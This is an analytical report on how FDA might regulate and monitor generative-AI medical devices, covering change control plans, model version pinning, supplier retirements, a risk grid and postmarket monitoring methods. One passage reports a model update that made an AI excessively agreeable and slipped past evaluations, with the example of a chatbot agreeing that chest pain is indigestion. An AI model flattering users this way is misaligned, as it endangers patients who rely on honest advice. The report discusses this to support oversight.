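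For generative AI, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding one sentence to a prompt ("if in doubt, reassure the patient") could alter thousands of answers, while rewriting the whole billing screen would alter none. Replacing the foundation model in a device that gives clinical advice will be hard to describe as insignificant, since the model writes the advice. There is a rough precedent in imaging. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists a chest X-ray product from Qure.ai that FDA cleared in January 2026. According to the product's public 510(k) summary, the company had replaced the neural network at the core of the software with a newer kind.

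The regulation applies to a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified", which presumes that the manufacturer knows about the change beforehand. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the manufacturer finds out afterwards or not at all. It is still responsible for the device, but it can no longer act before the change, as the regulation requires.

### What goes into a change control plan

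FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a device's application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans emerged as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. FDA issued its current final guidance on these plans in August 2025, replacing a version from December 2024.

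The guidance is a set of recommendations, but a company that relies on an authorised plan has to follow that plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan saves time only if the company makes the changes exactly as planned. If the company departs from the plan, the ordinary rule applies again, and if the change was significant, the company may be selling a device without the clearance it needs.

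FDA recommends three parts. The triage chatbot from the sepsis example can illustrate them. It is labelled as sending at least 95% of people with warning signs to an emergency department.

**The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans. For the chatbot, these might include replacing version 3 of the foundation model with version 4 from the same supplier and adding support for Spanish. FDA expects the device to keep its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use a plan to turn the chatbot into a tool that prescribes antibiotics.

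**The modification protocol** explains how the company will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures. The chatbot's manufacturer would say where its test conversations come from and how it keeps them away from the engineers who write the prompts. If it cannot retrain the supplier's model, it would describe how it adjusts the prompts instead. It would set pass marks in advance, perhaps 95% overall and no less than 93% in any language, and would not release a version that failed. It might release an update to two hospitals first, tell users what had changed, and provide a way to return to the old version, which would work only while the supplier still offered that version.

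In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, a more cautious model might catch more cases of sepsis but also send more healthy people to crowded emergency departments. The manufacturer should also consider the changes together, because a new model and a new language could each pass testing alone but fail when combined. FDA also asks for traceability, which means a reader can match every planned change to the tests that support it.

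None of the six worked examples in FDA's guidance is a generative tool. The examples include software for patient monitoring, skin lesions and ventilator settings. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an article from a health care law firm, describes a tension between change plans, which cover predefined changes, and generative systems, which may evolve in ways that a manufacturer cannot fully specify in advance.

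Some changes to generative tools should still fit within a change plan. A manufacturer can specify a move to a named model version, a yearly update of the guidelines the tool retrieves, or a stricter filter on what it may discuss, and can write a test for each. A plan to adopt "any future model from any supplier" is too open-ended. So is a plan to let the tool keep learning from its conversations with patients, because nobody can predict how it will change.

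The hard case is a successor model that the supplier has not built yet. The manufacturer wrote its tests around the failures of the model it already knew, and a new model may fail differently. One could argue that the model's identity matters little if the tests are good, because the protocol checks how the finished device behaves. That argument is more convincing when ordinary software confines the model to a narrow job than when a chatbot advises patients freely. FDA authorised UpDoc's change plan on the condition that its dosing logic stays deterministic, and this kind of boundary probably makes a plan for the surrounding conversation easier to accept.

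### Fixed versions and their limits

Most suppliers sell access to a model over the internet. A manufacturer can request the model by a general name, which refers to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, or by the name of a fixed version, which often includes a date. If the manufacturer uses the general name, the medical product changes on the day the supplier switches versions. Requesting a fixed version, or "pinning", keeps the product on the same trained model until the supplier retires it. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now, which seems like the minimum for a product that patients depend on.

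Pinning a model version only postpones the change. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before the company retired a publicly released model. That is reasonable for a company that sells a writing assistant, but a device manufacturer may need longer to test a replacement and take it through FDA review.

A pinned model can also behave differently if the supplier changes the software or hardware that runs it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. A manufacturer using a pinned version would still have been exposed to these bugs, and would have missed them if it checked only for new version numbers.

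So the contract has to cover more than retirement dates. Hall Render suggests that companies review their controls over versioning, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. The wording of the notice clause matters most, because if the supplier promises notice only of "material" changes, it decides what is material. A supplier that also serves banks and game studios cannot know which changes matter to a discharge summary. A better clause would require notice of specific events: a new version, a change to the safety filters, a retirement or a known fault. It would also guarantee a period when both the old and new versions run, so the manufacturer can compare them. A small manufacturer may not have the bargaining power to get all this.

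Some manufacturers avoid depending on an outside supplier by building their own foundation model. Aidoc's, for example, underlies two CT products that FDA cleared in early 2026. Others could run an openly available model on their own servers, where no supplier can retire it. They would then have to secure and maintain it themselves, and its medical knowledge would still go out of date.

The main defence against unannounced changes is to keep testing. In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing its model unexpectedly. Nightly testing is useful, but it can detect only changes in behaviour that the test cases exercise. It could miss a change in how the model handles pregnancy, for example, if no case involves a pregnant patient. The manufacturer also has to know how much the scores vary from night to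 night when nothing has changed, or it will mistake random variation for a change in the model. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to device companies, so it has an interest in the answer.

### How much a new version can change

The best-known measurement of a version change dates from 2023 and comes from outside medicine. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave that year's March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less responsive to prompts that asked it to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same task over the same period. The percentages don't measure current models or clinical work, but the cause is relevant to any manufacturer that has tuned its prompts to one version, because the replacement may be just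 as capable but respond differently to the same instructions.

Ordinary tests can miss such a change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said its automated evaluations and early user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. That fault could matter a great deal in a triage chatbot, because patients with chest pain often say it is probably just indigestion, and the chatbot might agree.

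The average score can also stay the same when individual answers change. Suppose a manufacturer tests both versions on the same 500 cases, and each gets 470 right, or 94%. If the new version fixed 20 of the old errors but made 20 new ones, 20 patients who would have had a correct answer last month would have a wrong one now. If most of those new errors concern anticoagulants, the hospital needs to know. The manufacturer should therefore compare the versions case by case, as well as comparing totals, and read the cases that went from right to wrong.

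### Question 24 and a confidential file for FDA

In Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how a device maker should find out that its supplier has altered the underlying model, and how it should judge whether the device is still safe and effective. According to Covington, FDA wants views on mechanisms including contracts and technical controls. In Question 22, the agency asks which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality system. Arnold & Porter describes options ranging from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before the change.

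Neither documentation alone nor prior authorisation suits a supplier's update very well. Documentation may come weeks after patients have started using the new model. Prior authorisation depends on the old model staying available while FDA decides, which neither FDA nor the manufacturer controls. A workable rule would probably have to deal with the supplier's timetable, either through the manufacturer's contract or through a duty on the supplier. Lenz thinks FDA's ideas for control after release may require new legal authority.

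FDA also proposes for discussion a Foundation Model Device Master File. A supplier would voluntarily give FDA confidential information about its model, and manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the file to an arrangement for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal the capsule's ingredients to the drug companies that buy it, but FDA needs to know them to assess drugs that use the capsule.

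According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health care tests and in patient subgroups, its guardrails, and the supplier's commitments about updates. FDA reviewers would see information the manufacturer may be unable to get. The supplier would submit the file once instead of answering the same questions for twenty customers. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

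Suppliers have little reason to take part. In Question 25, FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medicine is one market among many for a general-purpose model, and details of its training data are commercially sensitive and could help someone suing the supplier. Innolitics thinks openness could help a supplier stand out to medical customers, which may be true for a supplier that badly wants health care business. The lack of a legal route does not explain much of the reluctance, because the master file programme already exists and, according to Innolitics, FDA suggested in the minutes of a 2024 meeting that it could be used for a model inside another company's device.

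The file goes to FDA, so the manufacturer, which has to keep the device safe from day to day, may never read it. A file that FDA consults during an application also does little when the supplier changes the model eight months later. The most useful item for monitoring is the supplier's commitment to give notice of updates, which a manufacturer with enough bargaining power can already put in a contract.

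### A retired model in a discharge-summary product

Suppose a vendor sells two editions of its software. The basic edition drafts discharge summaries from the written record, and a doctor edits and signs each one. This edition is probably not a device. The fuller edition also advises patients directly about which symptoms mean they should come back to hospital. That function is a device, and FDA has cleared it through 510(k). Both editions use the same pinned model. On 1 March the model's supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model on 30 April, and names a successor.

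*The supplier* has now done most of what its contract with the vendor requires. On 30 April it will either reject requests for the old version or redirect them to the successor. If it rejects them, the product will stop and everyone will notice. Redirecting them is more dangerous, because the summaries will keep arriving but a different model will be writing them.

*The vendor* should first run the old model on its test cases and save the outputs, because nobody will be able to produce them after 30 April. It runs 400 past discharges through both models. The new model leaves out a changed medicine in 6 summaries, compared with 12 for the old one, but it leaves out a pending test result in 16, compared with 4. The engineers rewrite the prompt to ask for pending results and test again on fresh cases, because they have now tuned the prompt to the first 400.

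Federal device law requires none of this work for the basic edition. The vendor could switch models on 30 April and mention it in the release notes or not at all. The hospital has only the protections it negotiated, such as advance notice, a copy of the comparison and the right to delay the switch. If its contract includes none of these, it can still ask which model the product uses and look up that model's retirement date. It should also save a sample of March summaries so that its clinicians can compare them with May's.

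For the fuller edition, the manufacturer has to decide whether the new model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because the model writes the advice about coming back to hospital, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not. If FDA has authorised a change plan that covers this replacement, and the new version passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it before the deadline, record what it did and tell the hospital.

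Without such a plan, the manufacturer runs out of time, because four weeks of testing and two weeks of writing leave 18 days for FDA's review. FDA aims to decide a 510(k) in 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. A faster version, for certain changes to a company's own device, takes about 30 days, but it depends on well-established test methods, which generative AI mostly lacks. The manufacturer can ask the supplier for an extension or look for another cloud company that still hosts the old model. Otherwise it has to switch off the advice function at the end of April, and the hospital will need nurses to give patients standard written instructions until FDA clears the replacement.

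With the same notice, the regulated function could therefore be down for months while the unregulated one changes models overnight. Six months' notice would probably have been enough for both, but the vendor would have had to ask for it when it signed with the supplier.

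## FDA's 2026 ideas for monitoring generative AI devices, and the case for moving evidence to after release

FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about monitoring generative devices on 20 and 21 November 2024, 21 months before the discussion paper came out. The committee is a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members agreed that a manufacturer should propose how it will monitor a device when it applies to sell it. They thought this could be particularly important when little information is available about the device's foundation model.

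The committee wanted automated methods to record how people use a product after release and to detect drift, hallucinations and the injuries that result. It recommended comparing each hospital's data with the model's training data and setting performance measures for every subgroup of patients. Members also discussed tracking how often clinicians correct the output and following patients' long-term outcomes. They wanted results to reach community hospitals too, perhaps through registries.

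Some of this advice is hard to apply to generative AI. A company without the supplier's training data can compare local patients only with its own test cases. The committee acknowledged that information about foundation models may be limited and called for new tools to evaluate them.

According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), Dale Webster, a research director at Google, said that software can efficiently check the outputs of older AI, but people have to judge generated text, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and expensive. Thomas Maddox warned that heavy monitoring requirements could cut smaller and rural hospitals off from AI tools.

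Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, whose radiologists use AI widely, presented results from a panel of radiologists who had reviewed 3,000 reports. In each report, a generative tool had drafted the "impression", the summary at the end of a radiology report. The panel found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, and in 1% after radiologists had edited them. The minutes also give a figure of 0.5% for expert review and do not explain the difference. Kottler concluded that it may not be appropriate for generative AI to work autonomously in radiology. Radiology Partners employs radiologists, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Even so, the study is a good example of what clinicians can measure by reading real output, and it suggests that some serious errors remain after a specialist edits the draft.

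### The discussion paper and its risk grid

FDA published the discussion paper on 18 August 2026. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington. The 30-page paper contains 26 numbered questions and sets no policy. FDA says it isn't intended to address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

The paper starts with a way of ranking risk. FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions: information that does not direct anyone to do anything, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Three of FDA's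 examples, which Innolitics describes, show how the axes combine:

| Function | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Limited | Low |
| Advises a patient whether chest pain needs an emergency department | Directs an action | Severe | High |
| Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own | Takes an action | Severe | Near the top |

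The ranking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how independently the device acts. A device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts as independently as the stroke device but ranks lower, because its mistakes would usually do less harm.

FDA would judge an output by its function rather than its wording, so an instruction would still count as one with "talk to your doctor" added. A conversation can begin with general facts about headaches and end with advice to double a dose, so the agency is considering whole conversations as they might realistically develop. For tools that tell people whether to seek care, both unnecessary hospital trips and missed emergencies would count as errors.

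Functions for patients may rank higher on the grid than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to this. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model suppliers, and health systems, wants FDA to consider whether a qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it. That test seems right for a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment. But nobody checks the output of a triage chatbot used in the middle of the night, so the Chamber's test would put that chatbot high on the grid too.

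The Chamber supports the two axes but says manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on either one. It also fears that companies would design products to fall just inside a lower category if a small difference in description brought much lighter requirements. Covington points out that FDA has not said how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, or how much testing and monitoring each part would require. A manufacturer can therefore work out roughly where its chatbot belongs on the grid, but not how many conversations clinicians should review each month.

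### Measuring a device before release so that later results mean something

FDA compares testing a generative device to training a doctor, who takes exams and then practises under supervision but is not tested on every patient he or she might meet.

In benchmarking, the manufacturer would run a large set of test cases outside clinical care. It would test the finished product, with its prompts and filters in place, because the foundation model may behave differently on its own. FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The manufacturer would set the scoring rules and pass marks before testing.

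Clinical confirmation corresponds to supervised practice. FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge its output in real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a prospective clinical study, which might be a randomised trial.

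FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician in practice. The median clinician is probably the easier standard to meet.

These results become the baseline. If the manufacturer later changes a prompt or the supplier replaces the model, the manufacturer can rerun the benchmark and compare the results. But the two kinds of testing produce separate baselines, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the triage chatbot recognises 97% of sepsis cases in the benchmark and 95% when clinicians judge real conversations before release. A year later, clinicians review a sample of real conversations and again find 95%. This matches the earlier clinical result, but it would look like a decline of two percentage points if the manufacturer compared it with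 the benchmark.

Lenz points out that pass marks should follow from the requirements a company sets when it designs a device, but in this part of the paper FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product that has variable outputs and may keep changing. Until someone works that out, a company can set its pass marks at whatever level its product reaches.

### Three ways to monitor a device in use

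FDA describes three monitoring methods and would scale them to the device's risk. The manufacturer would be responsible for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals, clinicians and others may have a role.

**Re-benchmarking** means rerunning the test cases at intervals and comparing the scores with preset thresholds. The cases stay the same, so a drop in score beyond the usual variation probably comes from the product or from how the manufacturer scores it. This makes re-benchmarking the best of the three methods for catching a new model version or a badly edited prompt. It will miss a change in the patients, as any test with fixed cases would.

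A benchmark can also become less reliable over time. FDA lists data contamination among the problems with public benchmarks, meaning that the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Repeated testing makes this worse because each new model is trained on a later copy of the internet, and its score may rise without any improvement in its medical ability. A manufacturer can keep its test cases private, but it still has to send them to the supplier's servers every time it runs the test, so the contract should bar the supplier from training on them.

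**Sampled clinician review** means having clinicians independent of the manufacturer read some of the real inputs and outputs. They see what patients type, including things no test writer thought of, and can recognise an answer that is accurate but dangerously reassuring. Kottler's radiologists did something close to this. Reviewers are limited by what they are given to read. If a patient wrote only "a bit shivery and tired", a reviewer may agree with the chatbot that an appointment next week is fine, and only the hospital record would show that the patient had sepsis.

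**Monitoring for degradation** uses statistics that a computer can collect every day to detect drift caused by changes in the patients, in the data the device receives, or in the model and other components. The manufacturer of the triage chatbot might see the share of messages in Spanish rise from 5% to 15%, or the share of patients it sends to an emergency department fall from 12% to 8%. Either change is a reason to look more closely, but neither shows that any advice was wrong. The fall in emergency referrals might only mean that the flu season has ended. This method can also miss a real failure. If the chatbot starts sending fewer people with sepsis to hospital and more people with migraine, the overall share may not change.

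The methods are more informative when used together. If benchmark scores hold steady while clinicians find more errors, the patients or the records have probably changed. If the scores also fall, the product is the more likely cause.

Two of the methods compare later results with earlier ones, so they are poor at finding a fault present from the start. A chatbot that has always missed sepsis in pregnancy will show no degradation and will keep passing a benchmark that contains no pregnant patients. Only someone who reads real conversations or follows what happened to the patients is likely to find that fault.

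### The exchange FDA is considering

FDA writes on page 19 of the paper that its device centre "is considering whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" and to rely more on monitoring after release. It asks for views on this in Question 18. If FDA adopted the idea, a manufacturer might sell a device with less evidence than the agency would otherwise want, and supply the rest from real use.

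FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks, for devices going through premarket approval or De Novo, already offers something similar. Lenz notes that it says FDA may authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, if more data will be gathered later. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. It may now be more willing, since it linked the discussion paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting new medical products to market faster, and the TEMPO pilot already allows a similar approach for a few companies.

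Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics argued for moving evidence collection to after release at the November 2024 meeting, and the firm has made the fullest public case for it. A premarket study tests one version of the model on one group of patients months before launch, and the company pays for it before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the version patients are using now. Innolitics concludes that the change would save companies money while giving FDA more evidence. The firm sells such monitoring, so it would profit from the change. Its point about versions is still a good one, because the model in a premarket study may have been retired by the time many patients use the product.

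Moving evidence to after release can protect patients only if four conditions hold. The range of possible inputs must be too large to test properly in advance. Monitoring must reveal failures, and companies must be able to correct them, before they do much harm. Someone must also do the monitoring, and FDA must be able to require it.

### Is the range of inputs too large to test?

FDA says in the paper that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing of generative devices to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Rare failures support this most clearly. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a study of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. After release, at 100,000 conversations a month, the same failure would happen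 about ten times a month.

The objection is that a company can learn how often a device fails by testing a sample of inputs, just as pollsters interview a sample of voters. A few hundred well-chosen conversations will show whether a chatbot misses 2% of sepsis cases or 20%. This test is feasible, and a company that skips it saves money. The Chamber's comment, perhaps unintentionally, supports this objection. It asks FDA to evaluate the specific clinical tasks a device has to perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. A company that can list those tasks can also test how well the device performs them.

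A shadow deployment also gives much of the same information as early monitoring, without exposing patients to the output. This is a strong argument against moving evidence to after release for a chart summariser, which can run on real records for three months while its summaries stay hidden. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because its second question depends on the patient's answer to the first, and a patient who never sees the questions can't answer them. Actors can stand in for patients, but they are expensive and work from invented scripts.

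The large number of possible inputs is a reason to tolerate uncertainty about rare failures and long, open conversations, but a company should still know how often its product makes common mistakes.

### Will monitoring reveal failures soon enough?

Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham told the committee that monitoring typically reveals when a change in scanner settings or data collection has made a radiology AI tool worse. But a radiologist normally writes a final report on the scan, which gives the hospital something to compare the AI's output with. Patients who consult a triage chatbot at home usually get no second opinion, so there is no similar report to compare the chatbot's advice with.

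Clinician review can be slow to detect a problem. In the earlier sepsis example, the chatbot had about 1,000 conversations a month with people who had warning signs, and its miss rate rose from 2% to 4%. Suppose it has 50,000 conversations a month in all, and clinicians read 200 of them chosen at random. About four of the 200 will involve warning signs of sepsis. At a 4% miss rate, the reviewers would find a missed case about once every six months, by which time the chatbot would have missed about 250. They also couldn't infer from a single missed case that the rate had doubled.

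The manufacturer can do much better by choosing which conversations clinicians review. If they review 200 of the 1,000 that mention fever, confusion or fast breathing, they should find about eight missed cases a month, compared with four before the decline. This works because sepsis is a known danger with known signs. It does not help with unexpected failures, and Innolitics presents catching those as the main benefit of monitoring. Software might be able to read every conversation. In Question 20, FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, while recognising that they would need evaluation too.

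Monitoring is likely to detect common errors quickly in a heavily used product, especially where a clinician sees each output. Rare and serious errors may take months to detect, and premarket studies are also bad at finding them. Moving evidence to after release postpones this problem until patients are already using the device.

### Can a company correct a failure before much harm?

Faulty software is easier to withdraw than a faulty implant, because a company can switch off a chatbot in minutes but a surgeon has to operate to remove a heart valve. Dreyer said that when an AI tool performs badly after a change of scanner settings, clinicians go back to the old settings or stop using the tool for that purpose. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego described an AI tool for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that at first influenced clinical decisions in 20% of cases. The tool became less relevant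 as COVID-19 testing improved, and the health system stopped using it in 2020, which was an easy decision because a better option was available.

Repairing a device takes longer than withdrawing it, because a significant fix outside an authorised change plan may have to wait months for FDA's review. A hospital that has come to rely on the device may resist switching it off for that long. Thomas Radman also raised the question at the meeting of whether poor results at one site should lead to a recall everywhere.

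Monitoring and updates after release don't help patients who are harmed before anyone notices a problem. If a patient is given an unnecessary clot-dissolving drug and bleeds into the brain, updating the device the following week doesn't help that patient. Supporters can reply that patients also suffer while a useful device waits for approval, but weaker premarket evidence makes it harder to know whether a device is useful.

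Steven Posnack suggested a partial solution to the committee, a "prescale" phase between premarket testing and national release, in which a device would run at limited scale under controlled conditions. Dreyer said some institutions already do something like this before they fully release a tool. Limited scale would help because reviewers could read a larger share of conversations, and that share mainly determines how many missed cases occur before they see one. If they read one conversation in 250, as in the random sample above, about 250 missed cases occur for each one they see. If the chatbot starts in two hospitals and clinicians read one conversation in five, about five occur. After a national launch, there would be far too many conversations for the same reviewers to read one in five.

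FDA's grid, which ranks functions by independence and harm, is useful for deciding where to allow such an exchange, but it is incomplete because monitoring also depends on whether anyone will notice an error. A severe drug reaction is often obvious within hours, while an allergy missing from a summary may cause no trouble until another hospital prescribes penicillin two years later. FDA partly addresses this by considering a higher rank for laboratory, measurement and signal-processing functions, whose users often cannot check the result.

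### Will anyone do the monitoring, and can FDA insist on it?

Innolitics says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. Many probably will, since a product that gets worse loses customers. The firm also writes that the exchange would turn an upfront investment into a running cost. That creates worrying incentives, because a company can't sell a device until it finishes the study required before release, but after release it earns money even if its monitoring report is late. A company that is short of cash can cut its payments to clinician reviewers, and one that goes bankrupt will stop monitoring.

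The record so far gives little reason for confidence. Dreyer told the committee that after about a decade of AI in radiology, many cleared AI devices still lack sufficient oversight in real use. According to RAPS, one group that commented on the draft lifecycle guidance complained that the draft does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits.

Special controls are the best answer to the worry about enforcement. Jessica Paulsen of FDA's device centre told the committee that the special controls for an authorised sepsis device already include a plan for measuring its performance after release. She said the agency could create new device types for generative AI through the De Novo route, with their own monitoring requirements. But those requirements would not apply to a generative product that FDA clears through 510(k) as similar to an older type of device with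 no such control.

Lenz's doubts about FDA's legal authority make this problem worse because they concern its control over devices after release. If she is right, FDA could require less evidence before release and later find that it cannot demand the monitoring that was supposed to make up for it. It would be safer to have a binding monitoring duty in place before FDA accepts applications with less evidence.

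When FDA asked about monitoring AI devices in 2025, industry groups opposed universal postmarket requirements and wanted the agency to use existing quality measures according to risk, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed, the device makers' main lobby group, was among those pointing to the existing quality system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those comments answered a different request, so they do not show what AdvaMed thinks of accepting new obligations after release in exchange for lighter testing before it. They do suggest that manufacturers will support the lighter testing more readily than the new obligations.

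Weak premarket evidence also makes monitoring less reliable. Re-benchmarking and monitoring for degradation both compare later results with earlier ones, so they need a careful first benchmark and a trustworthy record of how the device performed when it was new. A manufacturer could still safely cut some premarket costs. It might do a thorough benchmark and a modest clinical study, then accept a limited release with heavy clinician review instead of running a large trial. This would be easiest to justify for a function whose errors are noticeable and do little harm.

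### More than 500 comments, and no policy yet

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the discussion paper and describes their advice as competing. The Chamber wants postmarket controls to rise gradually with risk, without abrupt steps between categories. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for risk-based oversight. Vaidya reported that provider groups asked for developers to be made answerable, which would also spare the groups' members some cost and liability.

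Most of these positions are not new. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the November 2024 meeting, AdvaMed argued FDA already had sufficient powers before and after release, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways. The college runs registries that hospitals can use to assess AI, so it stands to gain from more monitoring. The American Hospital Association (2025) told FDA that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for bias, hallucinations and model drift. The association also argued that gaps remain in device monitoring, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment.

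Public Citizen, a consumer group that sells no devices, went further in its 2024 testimony and asked for oversight "more stringent and demanding than current requirements". Its speaker, Robert Steinbrook, wanted strong monitoring after release, but he also wanted FDA to presume that some generative devices belong in the highest risk class, which would normally require more evidence before sale. On this view, monitoring adds to premarket evidence and cannot justify reducing it.

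FDA has said little about what it will do with the comments. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance". The latest sign of a next step is the plan to develop a policy, which Reuter reported two weeks after the deadline. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the lifecycle guidance that followed is still a draft.

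## What to measure: the kinds of risk and how each becomes a number

Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of a triage chatbot on the same 1,000 conversations, 50 of which describe emergencies. The old version gives wrong advice 60 times, including one missed emergency. The new version gives wrong advice only 40 times, but six of those are missed emergencies. Accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, while the share of emergencies missed rises from 2% to 12%. A manufacturer that looks only at accuracy will release the version that misses more emergencies.

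The accuracy score hides the problem because it counts every error equally and emergencies are rare. It also leaves out safety and usefulness, which Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) measure separately from accuracy in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. Most of them work for Google, which sells such models, but the distinction is sound. An answer can be accurate but unsafe if it gives precise details that help someone harm themselves, and an accurate, safe answer is no use to a patient who can't understand it.

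### FDA's ten benchmarking elements

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper divides a device's competence into ten elements: three on safety (S), four on clinical proficiency (E), two on generalizability (R) and one on agents (A). Innolitics lists the elements with the behaviour each would test.

| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device sends a patient for urgent care, and whether it sends too few or too many |
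| S.2 Staying within scope | Whether pressure, trick instructions or a long conversation can draw it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Whether it sounds sure about contested or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special populations |
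| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and considers enough diagnoses before settling on one |
| E.3 Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Whether readers understand it, and whether it pressures them or encourages over-reliance |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Whether answers hold up across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
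| R.2 Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool fails, and stops for human approval before an irreversible step |

The last element would apply only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, according to the law firm WSGR in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

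The list suits a chatbot better than a summariser. Unsupported statements and omissions, the main risks of a summary, have no element of their own and would presumably fall under task fidelity. Patient privacy has no element either, although the scope tests include some attacks that could expose data. A benchmark also can't show whether the product is available overnight, what it costs, or whether it gives nurses more work. *Monitor for value*, a guide for hospitals from the non-profit Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), adds response time, how often staff use or override the tool, time saved, readmissions and total cost. Hospitals can measure most of these better than manufacturers can.

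### From a list of risks to a list of tests

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) lists six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each. Testers check for factual errors and omissions by asking questions with agreed answers, and for harmful or out-of-scope advice by making requests the tool should refuse. The other four categories are privacy and security, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. One incident may belong to several categories, but testing each category separately makes it harder to overlook one.

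For example, a hospital may worry that its chart summariser will leave out allergies. It first defines a failure as a summary that omits a drug allergy listed in the record. It then collects 200 records that list a drug allergy and counts the summaries that omit it. It also needs records with no drug allergies, because a tool could pass the first test by inventing allergies for every patient.

Few hospitals can measure everything at once. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend starting with the most significant risks and tracking those that nobody can yet measure. This is good advice for hospitals too, because readers can easily mistake a blank row in a report for a zero.

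Each count also needs a severity scale. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, asked four doctors to rate every error from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings:

1. The error is not relevant.
2. It is negligible, such as a brand name in place of the generic name.
3. It alters a detail that might enter into a diagnosis or treatment.
4. It alters a crucial detail, and could delay diagnosis or affect treatment.
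5. It could lead to death.

The scale was made for clinical notes, but it works for most of the risks below. Privacy needs its own scale, based on how many people a leak exposes and how sensitive the information is.

| Risk | Count | Out of | What makes it severe | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
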